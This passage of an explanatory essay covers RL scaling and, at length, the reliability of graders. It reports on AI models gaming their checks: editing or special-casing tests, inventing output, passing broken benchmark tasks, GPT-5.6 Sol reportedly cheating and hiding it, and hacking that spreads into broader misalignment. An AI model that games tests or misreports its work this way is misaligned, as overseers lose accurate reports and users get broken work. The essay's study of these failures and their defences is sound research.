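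But one part of the Craftax results broke the trend. Of two models, the larger did better with $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations of training, the smaller did better with $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger was ahead again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the game lets the agent go down from the first level to the dungeon without fighting. Once the agent learned the way down, it stopped practising combat and could reuse the capacity it had needed for fighting, and a smaller model could play more games with the same computing power.

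Zheng and colleagues therefore argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. The warning is reasonable, but it rests on one irregularity in one game with one algorithm, and the overall trend was still useful for prediction. Zheng and colleagues expect that another algorithm might scale differently in the same game.

### Dividing the credit

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to divide progress in pretraining among its causes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They examined an earlier estimate that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, a set of improvements used together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the progress they could account for came from two changes whose benefits grow with computing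 power. One was the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which is partly a decision about data.

They left better data selection out of the total because they considered its estimated gain of up to threefold too uncertain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. When Nvidia trained models of the same size on equal amounts of three web datasets, average scores ranged from 53.2 to 60.1, a larger difference than the gain from the new network component the paper proposes.

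For RL, there may be no single answer to which matters more. Suppose a better algorithm triples what a model learns from any task, and better tasks quadruple what it learns with any algorithm:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 1 | 4 |
| New algorithm | 3 | 12 |

The total gain is 11. If the lab changes the algorithm first, the algorithm seems to add 2 and the tasks 9. If it changes the tasks first, the tasks seem to add 3 and the algorithm 8. Taking logarithms would give the same split in either order if the effects multiplied exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that real improvements overlap.

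A fair experiment would train both the old and new algorithms on both the old and new tasks, using the same pretrained model and the same computing power each time. It would tune both algorithms equally well, train long enough to estimate where performance levels off, and test in environments that neither set of tasks included. For the results to help a lab decide what to fund, the new algorithm and the new tasks should also have cost about the same to develop.

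The study of agent data by He and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. It varied the number of environments under both PPO and GRPO and found similar exponents. With GRPO alone, dividing the data budget differently changed success by 14 points. But PPO and GRPO are similar algorithms, so these results are only weak evidence of how much a fundamentally new one could add.

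## Can graders be trusted as models improve?

Reinforcement learning raises whatever score the grader gives, and a better algorithm raises it faster. If the grader rewards the wrong behavior, the model learns that behavior. A grader that worked well for last year's model may fail with this year's, because a more capable model can find more ways to earn a high score without doing the work.

### Two kinds of error

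A grader can reward a wrong solution (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, found that programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers, often because of notation. For example, a strict program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. Models that act as judges usually make the opposite error and accept wrong answers.

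Random grading errors mostly slow learning down. Suppose a grader rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but right answers still earn more. In one study in the survey, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

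Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because a model can learn the pattern.

### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a model's honest attempts at a kind of task succeed 20% of the time, and one attempt in 1,000 uses an exploit that the grader always rewards. Assume for simplicity that each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its average score. The exploit scores 1 and honest work scores 0.2 on average, so the odds of the exploit rise fivefold every round.

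| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the exploit | Score the grader reports | Tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 22% | 20% |
| 4 | 38% | 51% | 12% |
| 6 | 94% | 95% | 1% |

Someone who saw only the reported score would think training was going extremely well. In practice, GRPO takes smaller steps and honest attempts also improve, but the exploit keeps its advantage as long as it scores more often than they do.

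Exploits spread fastest on hard tasks. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the exploit would need about 66 rounds to make up half of all attempts, instead of between four and five. This is a problem for labs because they need hard tasks to keep improving their models. Rare exploits are also a risk. With Xiaomi's 25,000 rollouts per step, an exploit that worked on every task and turned up once in 1,000 attempts would appear about 25 times in the first step.

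In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect grader and trained small models to add and subtract decimals. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the models dropped the format and eventually caught up. When it accepted answers that were nearly correct, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% by about training step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the reward, and learning stalled.

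Another grader rewarded any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept doing the sums, but accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect grader. When the word was "python", the model wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The grader's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, since training could collapse even when false positives were very rare at the start.

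Weak tests don't always do this much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on short Python problems with their original tests and with stricter ones. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the original tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. By contrast, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half the graders too permissive reduced the model's real ability by 7 points. The Python tests may have done less damage because each weak test let through a different wrong program, so the model had no single trick to learn.

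### What audits have found

Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular repair, not every repair that would work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

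In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the prompt didn't mention. In one task, a repair could pass only if it included a function called "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the prompt didn't ask for. For example, one prompt described a single bug, but the tests covered three.

The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit picked tasks that a model often failed, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks it found alone make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. Three software developers had checked every task before the benchmark came out in 2024, so even careful human review missed many flaws.

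OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best models must have passed some of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were too loose or the models guessed a requirement that the prompt left out.

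### Faulty tests in training

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public set of training tasks. Two models read every condition in the tests and flagged any that might reject a correct repair. Agents then wrote alternative repairs that followed the bug report and ran the tests on them. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had tests that rejected correct repairs. The true share may be somewhat lower, because when two of the researchers checked 45 flagged conditions, both agreed with the models on only 33.

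The faults were much more common in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, the tests rejected correct repairs in 74% of the tasks that the starting model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one missing requirement to a prompt raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

Labs often drop tasks that a model never solves. This would remove 40% of the faulty tasks in this sample, but GRPO learns almost nothing from those tasks anyway. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves would remain, and they supplied about a fifth of the groups that carried a training signal. For example, one bug report asked for a warning without specifying the wording. All eight attempts in a group added a warning, but only two passed, both of which had reproduced the original programmers' sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording.

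Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, without those never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks, plus tests against wrong repairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |

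Runs on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than runs on the originals. The gains are small, and repeated runs differed by a few points, but every run on audited tasks had a higher average across the two benchmarks than every run on the originals. Filtering tasks by pass rate helped a lot in the earlier experiments on difficulty, but here it was no substitute for checking the tests.

In the audited tasks, about a quarter of the repairs that passed the tests were wrong. The extra tests in the last row caught only about a quarter of these and made no detectable difference to the results. The benchmarks may be unable to show a difference, because their own tests also accept some wrong repairs.

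### Stronger models find more loopholes

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt and tests, succeeded on 57.8%.

These figures count any passing patch that behaves differently from the reference repair, and some differences are harmless. If we count only tasks where the difference showed up on an input described in the bug report, the rates are 8.2% and 21.8%. Either way, the newer model's rate was more than two and a half times the older model's. The sample is small, but Sonnet 5.5's result hardly changed over three runs.

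Those models had been told to cheat. Rajan also examined 873 attempts that had passed the tests, taken from the data used to train an open coding agent. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be incorrect fixes. In a second training set, the figure was 5.4%.

Models can't yet reliably repair graders on their own. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct reference repair. A model judging whether each new test blocked its exploit was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. DeepSeek's quality-inspection agent presumably has the same problem. Running every new test on both the correct repair and the wrong one catches many of these mistakes, and with that check Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs.

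Some graders for office tasks have another kind of loophole: they ignore unwanted changes elsewhere in the system. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* looks for such graders, and Xiaomi's extra checks are meant to catch the same sort of damage. When many tasks come from one template, they all share the loophole, so the model meets it repeatedly.

Alibaba's Qwen team concludes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed way of grading can stay effective as models improve, and that graders have to develop along with them. Rajan's comparison of two Claude models supports this. A lab therefore has to test the grader again each time it reuses an old environment for a new model. This work can make graders harder to fool. In one project Rajan cites, models attacked and repaired graders in turn, which cut Claude Opus 5's success at fooling those in Terminal-Bench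 from 69.9% to 12.1%.

### Do newer models cheat less?

A model that can fool a grader won't necessarily do so. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do. It altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. The models were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong. Because no honest solution could pass the altered tests, every pass was a case of cheating.

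GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repository tasks where one expected result was wrong, and on 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one wrong expected result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models mostly edited the tests, even though they were told not to, while others wrote code that handled the test cases separately.

Small changes to the set-up greatly reduced cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the repository tasks, its cheating fell from 54% to 9% when it was allowed to stop and report a faulty task, though this option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. A model that cheats so much less under clearer instructions may have been cheating partly because it guessed that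 the user cared most about passing the tests.

More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Barber and Denain also reported in early 2026 that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, although their interviewees still considered it a top concern.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, cheated more than any other publicly available model it had tested and sometimes tried to hide it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR normally estimates how long a task a model can handle, but its estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

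Cheating seems to be less common in everyday use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results. GPT-5.5 did this far less often. Some newer models do cheat less, but this varies by developer and model, so labs can't count on the problem fading as models improve.

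### How hacking spreads

A faulty coding test could affect how a model behaves outside coding, because a model that learns to hack rewards in one setting may misbehave in others. Rajan cites research showing that reward hacking learned in the coding environments labs use for real training leads to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes reward hacking as highly generalizable.

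Hacking can also pass from one model to another. In a study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, six models learned by imitating recorded attempts, of which only 1.2% contained hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of RL, and their real performance collapsed. Checking that the recorded attempts had really succeeded, not just scored well, removed this inherited hacking.

For another remedy, researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked its use of shortcuts during training, and reduced the advantage of any rollout in which the pattern was strong. One small model's hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. For agents that use tools, stricter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing legitimate successes. According to the survey, researchers have tested each defence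 during training on only one task or a few models, so it isn't clear how well any of them would work across a lab's full mixture of environments.

### Grading without an exact test

For work like medical advice or a business report, labs often have a model grade the work against a rubric. The model may misapply a criterion, or the rubric may leave out something important. A more accurate grading model fixes only the first problem.

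In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers used RL to train a model on medical questions with a weak judge and compared the judge's verdicts with those of a panel of leading models. As training went on, the share of criteria newly credited by the weak judge that the panel found unmet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, this share didn't grow. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the model from before the training on 78.4% of the prompts. The trained model had apparently learned to meet the criteria at the expense of things the rubric didn't cover.

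Rubric training can work well when the judge and the rubric are good. In one study, training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model, while training with judges that were 81% accurate or less left it worse than when it started. In another, models trained on rubrics written with access to reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. Checklists also helped. A judge that used a checklist trained better models than specialised grading models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard test.

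Judges that reason before giving a verdict are harder to fool, but models can still learn to fool them. In one experiment, models trained with these judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for the final evaluation, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. Adding judges helps less than it seems to because they make similar mistakes; the votes of nine leading models were only about as informative as two independent votes.

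Other methods don't use a judge. In one, a model reasons about a question, and its reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer. On general questions, this reward ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a judging model and 61% for a rule-based checker. But the method needs a reference answer, so it is less suited to tasks like writing a business plan, where good answers can take many forms.

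A model can grade itself by rewarding whichever answer it gives most often. In one study, that answer was right only 37% of the time at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because even when the most common answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and so earned no reward. The rewards don't stay this accurate. In a longer run, their accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the score kept rising. Supplying correct answers from an outside source for a well-chosen fifth of the problems was enough to prevent a collapse.

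### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

If some tasks are much easier to grade well than others, we would expect models to improve unevenly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

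Software engineering has a similar gap. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects review patches that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, and found that many weren't good enough to merge. The maintainers cared about things the tests didn't measure, and training a model only to pass tests does little to teach it those things.

It's harder to show that the gap between verifiable and open-ended work is growing. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a verifiable coding benchmark, rose by 57 points in eight months. For open-ended work, there is only a first round of rejected papers, and a rejection doesn't show how close a paper came to the standard. The two results also share no common scale, so points on a coding benchmark can't be converted into progress towards a publishable paper. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which should show whether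 open-ended work is also improving.

The cause is also uncertain. Writing a research paper takes longer than fixing a typical bug and involves more decisions, so agents might struggle with it even if labs trained them with a perfect grader. A fairer comparison would use tasks that take people equally long and need similar knowledge, but differ in how easy the results are to check.
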